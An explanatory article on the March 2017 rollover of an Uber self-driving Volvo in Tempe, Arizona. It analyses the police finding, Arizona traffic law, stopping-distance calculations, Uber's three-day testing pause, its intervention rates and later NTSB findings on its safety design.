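# The March 2017 rollover of an Uber self-driving car in Tempe, Arizona, and Uber's brief halt to testing

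## Uber's testing in Tempe and the crash of 24 March 2017

On the evening of Friday 24 March 2017, a Honda CR-V turning left at a junction in Tempe, Arizona, a suburb of Phoenix, hit a Volvo XC90 that was driving itself and belonged to the ride-hailing company Uber. The Volvo ended up on its side, but nobody was seriously injured. Tempe police blamed the Honda driver and cited her for failing to yield to the oncoming Volvo, which had the right of way. *Self-driving car crash comes amid debate about regulations* (Christie and Hoffner, 2017) reported that Uber had suspended its self-driving cars in Arizona, Pittsburgh and San Francisco. The cars were back on the road early the next week.

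In a second and much better known collision, on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, examined that crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The same Uber unit ran both cars.

### Uber ATG and its test crews

That unit was Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (Uber ATG), which built and tested the company's self-driving cars. Uber created it in 2015 by hiring 40 experts away from Carnegie Mellon University's robotics department in Pittsburgh. Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022), an account of the 2018 death and the test programme behind it, reports that Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, thought the company's survival depended on self-driving taxis because human drivers could never compete with them on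 cost. He saw Google as the main rival; its project later became a separate company, Waymo. Uber spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the group, which grew to more than 1,000 employees within three years. The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* mentions that another developer has since acquired it.

By early 2017, morale at Uber ATG was poor. In August 2016 Uber had bought Otto, a start-up working on self-driving trucks, and one of Otto's founders, Anthony Levandowski, soon took charge of Uber ATG. Citing the technology site Recode, Morris (2017) reported in *Uber Suspends Arizona Self-Driving Tests after Crash* that at least 19 employees then left, and that some of the Carnegie Mellon engineers doubted whether it was ethical to deploy systems without testing them thoroughly, while Levandowski pushed for public demonstrations. These are second-hand accounts of staff complaints,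 and Morris thought it too early to connect them with the crash.

In autonomous mode, the software steered, accelerated and braked while a person behind the wheel stood by to take over, although press reports at the time often called the cars driverless. Uber called this person a vehicle operator; the more usual term is safety driver. In the early months of road testing, a second employee sat in the right-hand seat. According to Wired, the safety driver called out what lay ahead, such as a cyclist, a pedestrian or a stop sign, and the colleague checked on a laptop whether the system had detected it. If the software got something wrong, the safety driver could take control, which engineers call an intervention or disengagement, and the colleague wrote up the problem for the company to review. Uber announced in the autumn of 2017 that it would cut the crew to one, so the car in the March crash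 still carried two.

### From California to Arizona

Uber's first public trial began in Pittsburgh in September 2016. On 14 December it opened a second in San Francisco, its home city, without the permit that California required for testing autonomous vehicles on public roads. The permit cost only $150, but according to The Drive's *Self-Driving Ubers Are Picking Up Passengers in Arizona*, a holder also needed a $5 million insurance policy or bond and had to report the times a driver took control.

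Within hours of the launch, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) threatened legal action. Twenty other companies were testing under the permit, and the DMV saw no reason to exempt Uber. Thanawala (2016), in *Uber pulls self-driving cars from California roads*, reported Uber's reply that its cars were not "autonomous vehicles" under the state's rules, and so needed no permit, because they required constant monitoring by a human trained to take over at any time. Witnesses had meanwhile seen Uber's Volvos fail to stop for red lights. Uber said an incident outside the city's Museum of Modern Art showed why the cars required a human monitor, and hence why the permit rules did not apply. The argument has some logic, but it was awkward for a company that was promoting the same cars as "self-driving".

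After a week of talks failed, the DMV revoked the registrations of 16 Uber cars on 21 December, saying Uber had not properly marked them as test vehicles. KQED, the San Francisco public broadcaster, reported that the department's director had promised in a letter to speed up an application if Uber made one. Uber said it did not plan to take up the offer.

The Volvos left for Arizona by truck the next morning. Governor Doug Ducey used Uber's dispute with California to promote his own state, saying, "California may not want you, but Arizona does." In August 2015 he had signed an executive order that allowed companies to test self-driving cars on public roads without requiring them to report on the tests.

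The revocation explains why those particular cars went to Arizona that week, and the timing supports the view that Uber was leaving one regulator for a more lenient one. Uber declined to say whether its troubles in San Francisco had prompted the move when Kokalitcheva (2016) asked for *Uber’s Self-Driving Cars Are Headed to This State*. But the company was already in Arizona. In an August 2016 email later quoted by 12 News, a Phoenix television station, an Uber executive told the governor's deputy chief of staff that the company would begin testing "some self-driving functionality" that weekend, with safety drivers at the wheel. VOA's *Emails Detail Arizona Governor's Relationship With Uber* reports that when the emails came out in 2018, the governor's office rejected the suggestion that anyone had tested in secret.

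Passenger rides in Tempe started on Tuesday 21 February 2017, and Ducey took one of the first. Customers who ordered an UberX, the company's standard service, might get a self-driving Volvo at the usual price. According to Engadget's *Uber's self-driving vehicles are picking up folks in Arizona* (2017), Uber had brought 16 of the cars, which each carried two employees in front and up to three riders behind. The Washington Times (2017) reported that customers who preferred an ordinary driver could cancel and order again. By late March Uber had 21 vehicles registered in Arizona, was running more than a dozen of them, and had also obtained California permits for two cars. Police in Phoenix and Tempe told Christie and Hoffner that they knew of no accident involving Uber's test cars in roughly the three months before 24 March.

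### The collision

Tempe police released their crash report on Wednesday 29 March, with written statements from both drivers and from witnesses. The two articles that describe the report in most detail are *Uber Safety Driver*, a news story on the website of the Californian advocacy group Consumer Watchdog, and *Here's what happened in Uber's self-driving car crash* (Randazzo, 2017). Together they allow a fairly full reconstruction of the crash.

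McClintock Drive, one of Tempe's main roads, has three southbound lanes and a 40 mph speed limit at its junction with Don Carlos Avenue. The 2008 Honda was heading north on McClintock at about 6:30 p.m., the time given in TurnTo23's *Self-driving Uber vehicle involved in rollover crash in Arizona*. Its driver wanted to turn left into Don Carlos Avenue, which meant crossing all three southbound lanes.

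Traffic in the two lanes nearest to her had stopped. Her light was green, and she noticed about five seconds left on the pedestrian countdown. She turned in front of the stopped cars at 20 mph, by her later estimate. The third lane, next to the kerb, was still moving, and she could not see it clearly past the queue. "As far as I could tell," she wrote, the lane "had no one coming in it".

The Volvo was in that lane, travelling south in autonomous mode. The safety driver put its speed at 38 mph and wrote that the light turned yellow as the car entered the junction. He saw the Honda turning, but "there was no time to react", because the line of traffic had created a blind spot. The Honda driver had reached the middle lane and was about to cross the third when she saw the Volvo, and she could not brake in time. By their estimates, both drivers had very little time. At 38 mph a car covers about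 56 feet every second, and at 20 mph the Honda would have crossed an ordinary 12-foot lane in less than half a second.

The Honda hit the Volvo's left side and pushed it into a traffic-signal pole. The Volvo rolled, struck two cars waiting in traffic on the far side of the junction, and came to rest on its right side.

Both speeds in this account are the drivers' own estimates. Uber also put the Volvo's speed at 38 mph and denied that the car had accelerated, although a witness thought it had sped up to beat the light.

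### Where the accounts differ

Accounts differ on the number of vehicles involved. The police report supports four: the Volvo, the Honda and the two waiting cars. In the first hours, police said that one of the two colliding vehicles had hit a third, which 24/7 Wall St.'s *Self-Driving Uber Car Crashes in Arizona* (2017) repeated from the Arizona Republic, the main Phoenix newspaper. Government Technology's *Uber's Arizona Accident Raises Questions on Autonomous Vehicle Safety* still mentioned only "a third car" after the police report was public. A video caption above Randazzo's article reads "three-vehicle collision", although his text says the Volvo bumped two stopped cars. NESN's *Uber Driver Not Cited In Autonomous Vehicle Crash In Arizona* (2017), which summarises the Arizona Republic's later coverage, also mentions two stopped cars.

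It is less clear which lanes had queues. Randazzo and Business Insider's *Police*, both drawing on the police report, describe backed-up traffic in the two southbound lanes nearest the Honda. The safety driver's statement in that report mentions only a line of traffic in "the southbound left lane". Consumer Watchdog's *Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Detailed in Police Report*, also based on the report, describes the traffic as waiting to turn left. The version with two stationary lanes is better supported, because it fits the Honda driver's statement, in which she needed to check only the third lane for moving cars, and nothing the safety driver wrote rules out a second queue. In every version, standing traffic hid the two vehicles from each other until it was too late to avoid the crash.

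On the night of the crash, a police spokeswoman could confirm that someone had been behind the Volvo's wheel but not whether that person had been in control, according to TribLIVE's *Uber to suspend autonomous tests after Arizona accident*. Uber confirmed the next day that the car had been in autonomous mode. Tempe police later said the same, according to Insurance Journal's *Police Report on Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Tells Complex Tale* (2017).

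### The people involved and the police finding

Two Uber employees were in the Volvo, the safety driver in the left seat and a colleague beside him. Uber at first described both as safety drivers or operators, but Government Technology identified the colleague as an engineer, whose usual job on these runs was to gather data. The back seat was empty, as much by luck as by policy, because the car was part of the pilot project that let Tempe customers summon a ride.

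The first reports said there were no injuries. Fortune's *Uber’s Self-Driving Cars Are Back on the Streets of San Francisco* (2017) quoted an email in which the police spokeswoman wrote, "There were no serious injuries," and most later accounts follow her wording. It allows for minor injuries, which would not be surprising after an impact that turned over a large SUV.

By the weekend, police said that the Uber car had been obeying the law and that they had cited the other driver for a moving violation, according to the Associated Press story *Self-driving uber SUV struck during Arizona accident* (2017). The report of 29 March confirmed this and gave the offence as failure to yield. Police did not cite the safety driver.

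The police based their finding on the right of way. The Volvo was going straight and the Honda was turning across its path, so the Honda driver had to yield whether or not she could see into the third lane. The police could decide this without knowing what the Volvo's software had detected or how it had responded, and their report does not describe how the software may have tried to avoid the crash. Two witnesses who had been sitting in the stopped traffic gave statements. One said that the Honda had struck the Uber car. The other blamed the Uber car, but the police did not adopt his view.

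The NTSB later found that another vehicle had struck the test car in 33 of the 37 crashes involving Uber vehicles in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018, before the pedestrian's death, according to Fox Business' *Uber's 'self-driving' cars crashed 37 times in 18 months with one fatality*.

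## Was the Uber car driving safely?

The police determined which driver had to yield, but not whether 38 mph was a sensible speed for passing a line of stopped cars that hid anyone turning left. Most of the serious criticism of the Volvo was about that speed, since even a driver with the right of way can be going too fast for the visibility.

### Right of way and prudent speed

The Arizona Legislature's *28-772. Vehicle turning left at intersection* requires a driver turning left to yield to an oncoming vehicle that is already in the intersection or "so close to the intersection as to constitute an immediate hazard". The Volvo was that close, since the Honda hit it. The rule has no exception for a driver whose view is blocked, so she must wait or edge forward until she can see.

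Arizona's speed law also applies to a driver who has priority. Its opening subsection forbids driving faster than is reasonable and prudent given the "actual and potential hazards then existing" (Justia, *28-701 Reasonable and prudent speed; prima facie evidence; exceptions*, 2010). A later subsection lowers the maximum to a prudent speed when a driver approaches and crosses an intersection, or when other traffic creates a special hazard (FindLaw, *Arizona Revised Statutes Title 28. Transportation § 28-701*). The Volvo was 2 mph under the posted limit, but that is not a complete defence, because a junction where standing traffic blocks the view is a fair example of a potential hazard.

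However, the Arizona Supreme Court has not read this law as a duty to slow down at every junction. In *Wolfe v. Ornelas* (1958, published by Justia), it considered a jury instruction that seemed to make a driver on the main road automatically negligent for keeping to a lawful speed at an intersection, and thought the instruction was wrong. The court said drivers had to suit their speed to the hazards and be able to avoid people who entered the road legally. The Honda driver had failed to yield, so she does not obviously belong to that group. It is therefore unsurprising that police did not cite the safety driver, although a civil court could still have asked whether 38 mph was prudent.

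Arizona's crash form also ranks the parties by fault but doesn't record each one's share. *Drivers are dangerous*, a post on a website about Arizona cycling law, quotes the state manual's instruction to list first the party that caused the collision "or was most at fault". An officer can therefore list the Honda first without deciding that the Volvo's driving was faultless.

### The case for the Volvo

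The same post makes the best argument for the Uber car. Its author regards the crash as a very common one with a simple explanation: drivers turning left must wait, and this one did not. The Volvo was under the speed limit and went through on a yellow light, which is legal. The author objects to saying that it "tried" to beat the light, because it did beat it, and "That's how signals work." If the car had braked hard on a fresh yellow because somebody might turn illegally, the driver behind might well have run into it.

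In 2017, a self-driving test car that braked for every possible violation would have risked being rear-ended. Insurance Journal noted that critics more often complained that self-driving cars were too cautious, and that other drivers had rear-ended Waymo's cars because the cars slowed or stopped where a person would have kept going.

The author also doubts that the queue was standing still, and suggests that the cars in the two nearer lanes were moving slightly ahead of the Volvo and screened it from the Honda. The Volvo would then have been travelling with the traffic and had much less reason to slow down. But this does not fit the statements to police. The Honda driver described turning in front of stopped cars, and it is hard to see how she could have crossed two lanes of moving traffic without being hit sooner. The post also gives the wrong cross street.

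Its argument about rear-end crashes is sound, but it applies only to braking hard at the last moment. A driver can instead slow gently some distance before a junction, which gives the traffic behind time to respond.

### What the witnesses saw

One of the two witnesses in the stopped traffic sided with the Honda driver. In a statement quoted in *Here's what happened in Uber's self-driving car crash*, he said the Uber was "trying to beat the light" and had accelerated hard, which the company denied.

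Government Technology reported that the Honda driver also told police the Uber appeared to accelerate. That would make two people against the company, but her published words are weaker evidence because she wrote that she saw a car "flying through the intersection", which describes speed, not acceleration. She was also the driver police had cited. According to Insurance Journal, no other witness in the police report said the Uber was at fault.

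The witness may have been honest but mistaken. To someone sitting in stopped traffic, a car passing in the next lane at 38 mph looks fast and can easily seem to be accelerating, particularly when the light is changing. The safety driver and Uber contradicted him, but both had an interest in the answer. A record of the Volvo's speed in the ten seconds before the crash would be much stronger evidence than either side's account and would settle the point. Uber's denial was specific enough to suggest that the company had consulted such a record.

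### When the light changed

The safety driver said in his statement that the light turned yellow as he entered the junction, but Uber told Business Insider that the car had held 38 mph while "approaching the yellow light". The discrepancy may be due to loose wording by a spokesperson or a reporter. It matters because the car would have had to choose between stopping and continuing only if the light turned yellow before it reached the junction.

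Uber said its software would always continue through a yellow light at the car's current speed if there was enough time to get through the junction. The company also trained its vehicle operators to take over at a yellow light if they did not feel comfortable proceeding. So if there was time to cross but the junction looked risky, the software, as Uber described it, would continue unless the operator took over.

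Whether a driver could have stopped depends on how far the Volvo was from the stop line when the light turned yellow. A driver at 38 mph who takes one second to respond travels 56 feet before braking. Braking gently, at 10 feet per second squared (about a third of the acceleration due to gravity), takes another 155 feet, for a total of 211 feet. At a steady 38 mph, the car would cover that distance in 3.8 seconds. If the light turned yellow less than 3.8 seconds before the Volvo reached the stop line, a driver could not have stopped gently, and continuing was the normal choice.

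A more cautious rule would be to stop whenever a gentle stop is possible. It often leads to the same decision as Uber's rule, but the two differ if the yellow is long. With an assumed yellow of 4.5 seconds, a car 251 feet from the line could still reach it before red. Between 211 and 251 feet, the cautious driver would stop, while a car that needed only to enter before red would go. If Uber's software also required the car to clear the far side in time, that range would shrink or disappear.

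The Honda driver saw five seconds left on the pedestrian countdown. At many American junctions, the countdown reaches zero as the light turns yellow. If this one did, and the Volvo entered the junction just as the light changed, the Volvo would have been about 279 feet away when she looked at the countdown. Her account and the safety driver's can therefore both be true. A driver at that distance who noticed that the green was about to end could have stopped gently, but no rule required it.

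The yellow light is less important than the headlines suggested. On the safety driver's account, Uber's rule never applied, and on the less favourable account it would matter only if the light had been yellow for nearly four seconds. Nobody said in the published statements that the light had turned yellow that early, or that it was red. The car's camera images of the signal, matched with its position and speed, would show exactly when the light changed. The log of the software's decisions would show whether it had recognised the yellow.

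### The San Francisco red light

Some reporters were reluctant to take Uber's word about a traffic light because its account of another, three months earlier, had been doubtful. On the first day of Uber's San Francisco trial, a taxi's dashboard camera filmed a test car running a red light. Worland (2016), in *Uber's Self-Driving Car Ran a Red Light in San Francisco*, reported that Uber blamed "human error" and had suspended the driver. The company added that such mistakes were why it believed in building self-driving cars.

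In February 2017, however, the New York Times reported that the car had been driving itself, citing two Uber employees and internal documents. *Uber lawsuit highlights the rush to conquer driverless cars* (Issac and Wakabayashi, 2017) is a syndicated version of that article. The employees spoke anonymously because they had signed nondisclosure agreements, but the documents support their account. The documents also recorded that the cars' mapping programs had failed to recognise six traffic lights in the San Francisco area.

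Later accounts made the failures sound worse. Morris (2017), in *Uber's Self-Driving Systems, Not Human Drivers, Missed At Least Six Red Lights*, described six unrecognised traffic lights as six red ones. The Times article describes one car running one red light, and Insurance Journal likewise counted that case and five other failures to recognise traffic lights. The Drive pointed out that the reports California requires from permit holders would have shown whether the driver or the software was in control. Uber had no permit and filed no reports.

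Within a week of the Tempe crash, Sulleyman (2017) suggested in *Self-driving Uber software behaved like a human before crashing, suggests eye-witness* that, in the San Francisco red-light case, the Volvo's sensors might have missed the changing signal or the software might have made the car speed up. A year later, Fortune (2018) described the red-light case and the Tempe rollover as part of the same series of troubles in Uber's programme.

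The earlier case is a good reason to want evidence from Uber, but it is poor evidence about what happened in Tempe, where the light was yellow and the car had the right of way whether or not its software had read the signal correctly. The police finding did not depend on Uber's honesty. The claim that the car held a steady speed and the description of the yellow-light rule do rest mainly on Uber's word.

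### The hidden car

Even if everything Uber said about the light was true, the Honda still came out from behind a queue of cars. The Volvo could stop in time only if it detected the Honda early enough, given its speed.

A short calculation shows how early. Let v be the Volvo's speed, and let t be the time between the moment the Honda becomes visible and the moment of impact if nobody brakes. The Volvo then has a distance of v × t in which to stop. It uses up v × r of this during the reaction time r, and v² ÷ 2a while braking at a rate a. The distances fit only if v × r + v² ÷ 2a is no more than v × t. Dividing by v and rearranging gives:

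v ≤ 2a(t − r)

The highest safe speed therefore rises in direct proportion to the warning time left after the reaction.

Nobody has published the real values, so this illustration assumes hard braking on a dry road at 0.7 g (22.5 feet per second squared) and a computer that reacts instantly. If the Volvo could see the Honda only while the Honda crossed one 12-foot lane at 20 mph, it had 0.41 seconds of warning and could have stopped in time only from about 13 mph or less. A full second of warning raises that limit to about 31 mph, still below the Volvo's 38 mph.

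The table uses the formula in reverse to show how long the Honda would have to be in view before the impact for the Volvo to stop from a given speed. It also gives the distance the Honda would cover in that time at 20 mph.

| Volvo's speed | Warning needed, instant reaction | Honda travels | Warning needed, one-second reaction | Honda travels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 mph | 1.24 s | 36 ft | 2.24 s | 66 ft |
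| 30 mph | 0.98 s | 29 ft | 1.98 s | 58 ft |
| 20 mph | 0.65 s | 19 ft | 1.65 s | 48 ft |
| 13 mph | 0.42 s | 12 ft | 1.42 s | 42 ft |

Thirty-six feet is the width of three 12-foot lanes. Even with perfect reactions, a Volvo doing 38 mph would have needed to track the Honda for roughly its whole path across the southbound side, including the part behind the queue. A person with a one-second reaction time would have needed to see the Honda before it began to cross.

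This supports the safety driver's statement that there was "no time to react". With 0.41 seconds of warning, immediate hard braking would have slowed the Volvo by about 6 mph and left it less than two feet short of where it was when the Honda hit it. That might have changed the point of contact on the Volvo's side, but it would hardly have prevented the crash. Business Insider compared the case with the May 2016 death of a Tesla driver who was using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. Federal investigators concluded that the Tesla driver had seven seconds to brake, far longer than anyone in Tempe had after the Honda came into view.

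The car's sensors might have had more time to detect the Honda than the safety driver had to see it. Uber's Volvos carried a lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, on the roof. From that height it might have detected the top of the Honda over a row of low cars, though not over a van. Consumer Watchdog, reposting a press report, asked what the car's sensors could see past the traffic and how the software used that information. An industry analyst quoted there said, "Seeing is one thing, decision making is another." Even if the system had tracked the Honda through the queue, it would still have had to predict that the Honda would keep coming.

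### Slowing down before the junction

If braking late was useless, critics can still argue that the Volvo should have approached the intersection more slowly. Business Insider asked whether a human driver who saw someone struggling to turn left through heavy traffic would have treated the yellow light differently. But the safety driver said he could not see the Honda that was turning left.

Scientific American's *Redefining "Safety" for Self-Driving Cars*, an essay by a researcher who builds such vehicles, makes a better version of this criticism. The researcher argues that a careful driver could slow down without seeing the Honda, because she would notice that she couldn't tell whether anyone was turning across her lane. In the researcher's view, a self-driving car should be "the ultimate defensive driver", ready for other people's mistakes, and its developers should test it against vehicles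 that act as adversaries.

Driving the last 200 feet at 30 mph instead of 38 would have delayed the Volvo by only about a second. The Honda needed roughly that long to clear the kerb lane, so the two cars might narrowly have missed each other. This would have been luck, since on another evening the same delay could put a car in the path of a different driver. The dependable benefit of a lower speed is that the car needs less warning and any crash is less severe. At 20 mph, the Volvo would have had little more than a quarter of the kinetic energy it had at 38.

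The essay goes too far when it says the Uber "wasn't programmed to" slow down. Its account of the crash comes from media reports, and Uber had described only what the software did at yellow lights. A steady 38 mph up to the junction is equally consistent with software that ignored blocked views and software that could see over the queue and judged the way clear.

An ordinary driver probably would not have slowed either. Consumer Watchdog carried a report that described this kind of collision as "all too common", which suggests that many people drive past queues as the Volvo did. Whether the car drove well enough depends on the standard. Compared with an average driver, and in terms of traffic law, it did nothing unusual. But companies promoted these cars as a way to remove human error from the roads, and executives regularly cited a federal figure attributing 94 percent of crashes to people.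 By that standard, passing a queue that blocked its view at nearly the speed limit was a weakness, even if another driver's mistake exposed it.

The safety driver could have slowed the car himself. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, written for the investigation of the 2018 death, says Uber trained its vehicle operators to hover over the wheel and brake pedal, ready to take over, and to recognise erratic drivers before they did anything dangerous. The training scenarios included drivers who broke the rules. The report describes the programme as it was after the later crash, so the safety driver of March 2017 may have had different instructions. If his were similar, the time to act was on the approach, when he could see the queue but not the Honda. But it is a lot to ask a safety driver to overrule a car that is keeping its lane, obeying the speed limit and heading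 for a green light.

The Volvo's sensor recordings would show when the Honda first became detectable. The software logs would show when it registered the Honda as a moving vehicle, what path it predicted, whether it treated the space behind the queue as a hazard, and when, if ever, it commanded the brakes. Uber published none of these records at the time, and no later release is known.

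## Was a weekend's pause enough?

Uber had the Volvo's recordings and logs, and decided in less than three days that its self-driving cars could go back on the road. It never explained what it had checked. Critics objected to both the length of the suspension and Uber's silence afterwards, and the complaint about its silence is much stronger.

### From Friday evening to Monday afternoon

After the crash on Friday 24 March 2017, Uber stopped its cars in Arizona, Pittsburgh and San Francisco. Somerville and Cherelus (2017) date the suspension to the Friday in *Uber resumes self-driving program three days after Arizona crash*, while the Associated Press (2017) reports in *Uber suspends self-driving car program in 2 states* that Uber grounded its San Francisco cars "over the weekend". The crash was in the evening, so the two dates are probably only hours apart.

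Uber resumed testing first in San Francisco. At 8:34 a.m. Pacific time on Monday, about 62 hours after the crash, Fortune carried a Reuters report that Uber's cars were driving there again. Testing in Arizona and Pittsburgh was still suspended when the Associated Press story appeared around midday, which is why its headline mentions two states although Uber had stopped testing in three. BuzzFeed News' *Uber’s Self-Driving Cars Are Back On The Road After A Crash* reported that Uber meant to restart both later that day. By late afternoon on the East Coast, a spokeswoman had told Somerville and Cherelus that a brief investigation was over and that Uber had cleared its cars in all three cities. A CNN story carried by Gant News says the tests in Arizona and Pittsburgh did resume on Monday.

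The CNN story is less clear about San Francisco, where regulators had stopped Uber's testing in December. Anand's *Internal Metrics Show How Often Uber’s Self-Driving Cars Need Human Help* reports that Uber had already returned some cars to the city's roads earlier in March, so the weekend's halt interrupted a programme that had only just restarted. CNN mentions only Pittsburgh and Arizona as grounded by the crash, then says that testing had also resumed in San Francisco, so a reader could easily conclude that Uber had been absent from the city all winter.

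The Associated Press noted one difference between the sites, that California did not let passengers ride in the cars. Fortune added that Uber had only two cars registered there and described the San Francisco programme as being in "development mode". Restarting there first therefore exposed the fewest people to risk, although neither report gives this as Uber's reason. Keeping passengers out was only a partial safeguard, because it did not protect other drivers or pedestrians. The Volvo that rolled over in Tempe had no passengers in it either.

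### The case for a short pause

One view is that Uber did more than the crash required. Police had blamed the other driver by the weekend, and Uber had stopped voluntarily. A taxi firm would not normally take its whole fleet off the road in three cities because another driver had turned across the path of one of its cars. The Day's *Uber resumes self-driving car program after brief suspension* reports that Uber said it had paused to better understand what had happened in Arizona and now felt confident about returning the cars to the road.

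A weekend is also long enough for some kinds of review. Engineers with one car's recordings should be able to find out fairly quickly whether a sensor had failed, whether the software had detected the Honda, and whether the car had sped up at the yellow light. If the car had worked as designed and Uber was content with the design, the company had little reason to wait longer.

Uber probably did not have time between Friday night and Monday morning to reconsider the design itself. If its engineers had concluded that the cars should slow down beside a queue that blocks the view, they would have had to write the change, test it in simulation and on a closed track, and make sure that it did not cause needless braking elsewhere. The short pause was therefore reasonable as a check for a malfunction, but it is hard to defend as a review of how the cars handled hidden traffic. Uber did not say publicly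 which it had carried out.

### What Uber did not publish

The Tempe police released their report on Wednesday 29 March, two days after Uber resumed testing. Until then, the public could not read the witness's allegation that the Volvo had accelerated. Uber did not necessarily act hastily, since it could consult its own data without waiting for the police. But it published no findings to show that the cars were fit to return, so the public had to rely on the company's word.

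Uber told reporters that it had cooperated fully with the police. According to the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog, however, Uber would not say whether it had given the police sensor data or camera images, and the police did not comment either. The group called on Uber to release all the data from the crash. Its privacy director argued that the interaction between "robot cars" and human drivers needed research, and said that companies like Uber were using "our public roads as their private laboratories".

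The demand for all the data probably went too far. Camera recordings from a busy junction show bystanders and number plates, and the raw output of Uber's software might have revealed commercial secrets while Waymo was suing the company over allegedly stolen technology. Uber could have published much less and still answered the main questions. The NTSB later did this for the 2018 death, using records that Uber supplied. Its *Vehicle Automation Report* has a table of the last ten seconds before that impact, listing the car's speed, how the software classified the pedestrian, the path it predicted for her, and when it detected an emergency. A similar table for March 2017 would have fitted on a page or two.

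Arizona did not require companies testing self-driving cars to file even a basic crash report. If the Tempe crash had happened in California, Uber would have had to file a report with the DMV. Companies there had to disclose crashes that reflected badly on them. Waymo reported 13 accidents in the state in 2016, including one in which its car hit a public bus and, by the company's own account, was at fault.

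Arizona's officials did not make up for the missing rule by asking companies for information. The governor's 2015 order had set up a committee to oversee self-driving vehicles, but IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that the committee met only twice. One of its representatives told investigators that further action had seemed unnecessary as long as companies obeyed the order and existing law. The investigators also asked whether the committee or the state's transport and public safety departments had sought information from the companies to monitor the safety of their testing, and were told that these bodies had collected none. The rollover on a main road in Tempe therefore appears to have prompted no state request for Uber's data.

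Federal rules would now require a report of such a crash. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) gives the companies it names five days to report a crash involving an automated driving system if, among other triggers, a vehicle has to be towed away. The order covers prototypes with safety drivers, and in May 2026 the agency said in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) that it was keeping the order in its current form. However, the required form holds only basic information, and a company can ask the agency to keep its narrative of the crash confidential.

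### How often safety drivers took over

Internal Uber figures leaked about a week before the crash show how often safety drivers had to intervene in the programme the company was restarting. *Uber Sharply Lags Competition in Self-Driving Progress* (Morris, 2017) summarised documents obtained by Recode for the week ending 8 March. Uber's cars drove just over 20,000 miles in autonomous mode that week. Safety drivers took control about once every 0.8 miles. About once every 200 miles they made a critical intervention, one that avoided hitting a person or causing serious property damage.

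These rates imply roughly 25,000 interventions in the week, about 100 of them critical. If Uber classified these correctly, its safety drivers were preventing something serious about 14 times a day across the fleet.

A law professor who advised the federal government on automation told Anand that a single week's figures are a poor guide. Safety drivers also seemed to intervene regularly out of caution when no accident was imminent, and Uber said its count could include a car handing back control near the end of a trip. The figure for critical interventions is less open to this objection, but it varied widely. MyJoyOnline, a Ghanaian news site that carried a report on the same leak, gives the weekly averages from the start of February as 125 miles between critical interventions, then 50, 160, 115 and 196. The "one in 200 miles" figure therefore reflects the best of those five weeks.

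The Arizona figures, which Anand obtained separately, cover two routes in the week of 5 March:

| Measure | Scottsdale Road | Arizona State University loop |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between interventions | 0.67 miles | 1.3 miles |
| Average distance between "bad experiences" | 2 miles | 7 miles |

Uber used the term "bad experience" for hard braking, jerking or anything else that might startle a passenger. In its report, the company called that week's passenger experience on Scottsdale Road "not great" and noted that the previous week's tests had included one "harmful" incident, which might have injured somebody. The university loop looked better, with no critical interventions in 449 miles, but that is a short distance. At the fleet's average of one critical intervention every 196 miles, a car would go 449 miles without one by chance about one time in ten.

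Press reports compared Uber unfavourably with Waymo, which had reported only 0.2 disengagements per 1,000 miles to California's regulator. Uber's rate works out at about 1,250 per 1,000 miles, but that counts all interventions, whereas Waymo said in its report that it left out many thousands of routine disengagements a year. Uber's rate of critical interventions, about five per 1,000 miles, is a fairer comparison. It was still some 25 times Waymo's rate, though the definitions differ and Uber drove many of its miles in central Pittsburgh.

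This shows how far Uber relied on its safety drivers, though it isn't direct evidence about the crash. A safety driver can prevent a collision only if there is time to act, and the driver in Tempe wrote that he had none. A second or two of warning was presumably enough for some of the roughly 100 critical interventions in early March, but a car emerging from behind a queue of traffic may give less. A serious review would have examined which hazards were too sudden for a human backup, and whether the software could avoid them by driving differently beforehand. Uber may have examined this over the weekend, but if so, it did not publish its findings.

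### Thirty-seven crashes

The NTSB counted 37 crashes involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode from September 2016 to March 2018. The count appears to support Uber, since another vehicle struck the test car in 33 of them. Of these, 25 were rear-end crashes and eight were sideswipes. In the other four, one test car hit a bent bollard that stuck out of a bicycle lane, another hit a parked car after its safety driver swerved away from an oncoming vehicle, and a passing pedestrian damaged two more cars while they were stationary.

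The automation report does not identify the rollover separately. If Uber's records were complete, it must be among the eight sideswipes, because the Honda hit the Volvo's left side and no other category fits. A reader could not tell from the count that one of these collisions had put a large SUV on its side, or what the software had done beforehand.

The total is weak evidence of good driving in any case. Unexpected braking can help cause a rear-end crash, even when the other vehicle does the hitting. In early 2017, Uber's cars braked hard or jerked often enough that the company measured it weekly. The NTSB does not say how many of the 25 rear-end crashes followed abrupt braking, so the count does not show whether the software was at fault. The count also comes without the total mileage needed to compare Uber's crash rate with that of ordinary drivers.

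### The year after the rollover

Two of Uber's choices about its safety backup look unwise in hindsight. In October 2017 it went from two people in each car to one. The second person had made no difference in the March crash, so Uber was not ignoring a lesson from it, but the change removed a colleague who could notice and report a safety driver who wasn't watching the road. Uber also made little use of its driver-facing cameras. It told the NTSB that it checked them infrequently, usually after a report of a possible infraction. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 safety drivers breaking its ban on phones, of whom it retrained nine and dismissed nine.

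Uber's other choice was to limit emergency braking. By March 2018, its software responded to an emergency by withholding any planned braking for one second while it checked that the danger was real or the safety driver took over. Uber called this "action suppression" and adopted it because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake hard unnecessarily. If the danger remained after that second, the car braked if it could still avoid a collision within its permitted braking limit. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually, without braking hard to reduce the force of the impact. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own automatic emergency braking whenever a car was in autonomous mode.

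The NTSB says gentle adjustments might not be enough if, for example, a hidden pedestrian darts out in front of the car. In an emergency, Uber relied mainly on the safety driver. But a year earlier in Tempe, a hidden vehicle had appeared too late for a safety driver to do anything. This is the best reason to think Uber had not learned the lesson of the rollover, although the company may have considered it and judged false alarms to be the greater danger.

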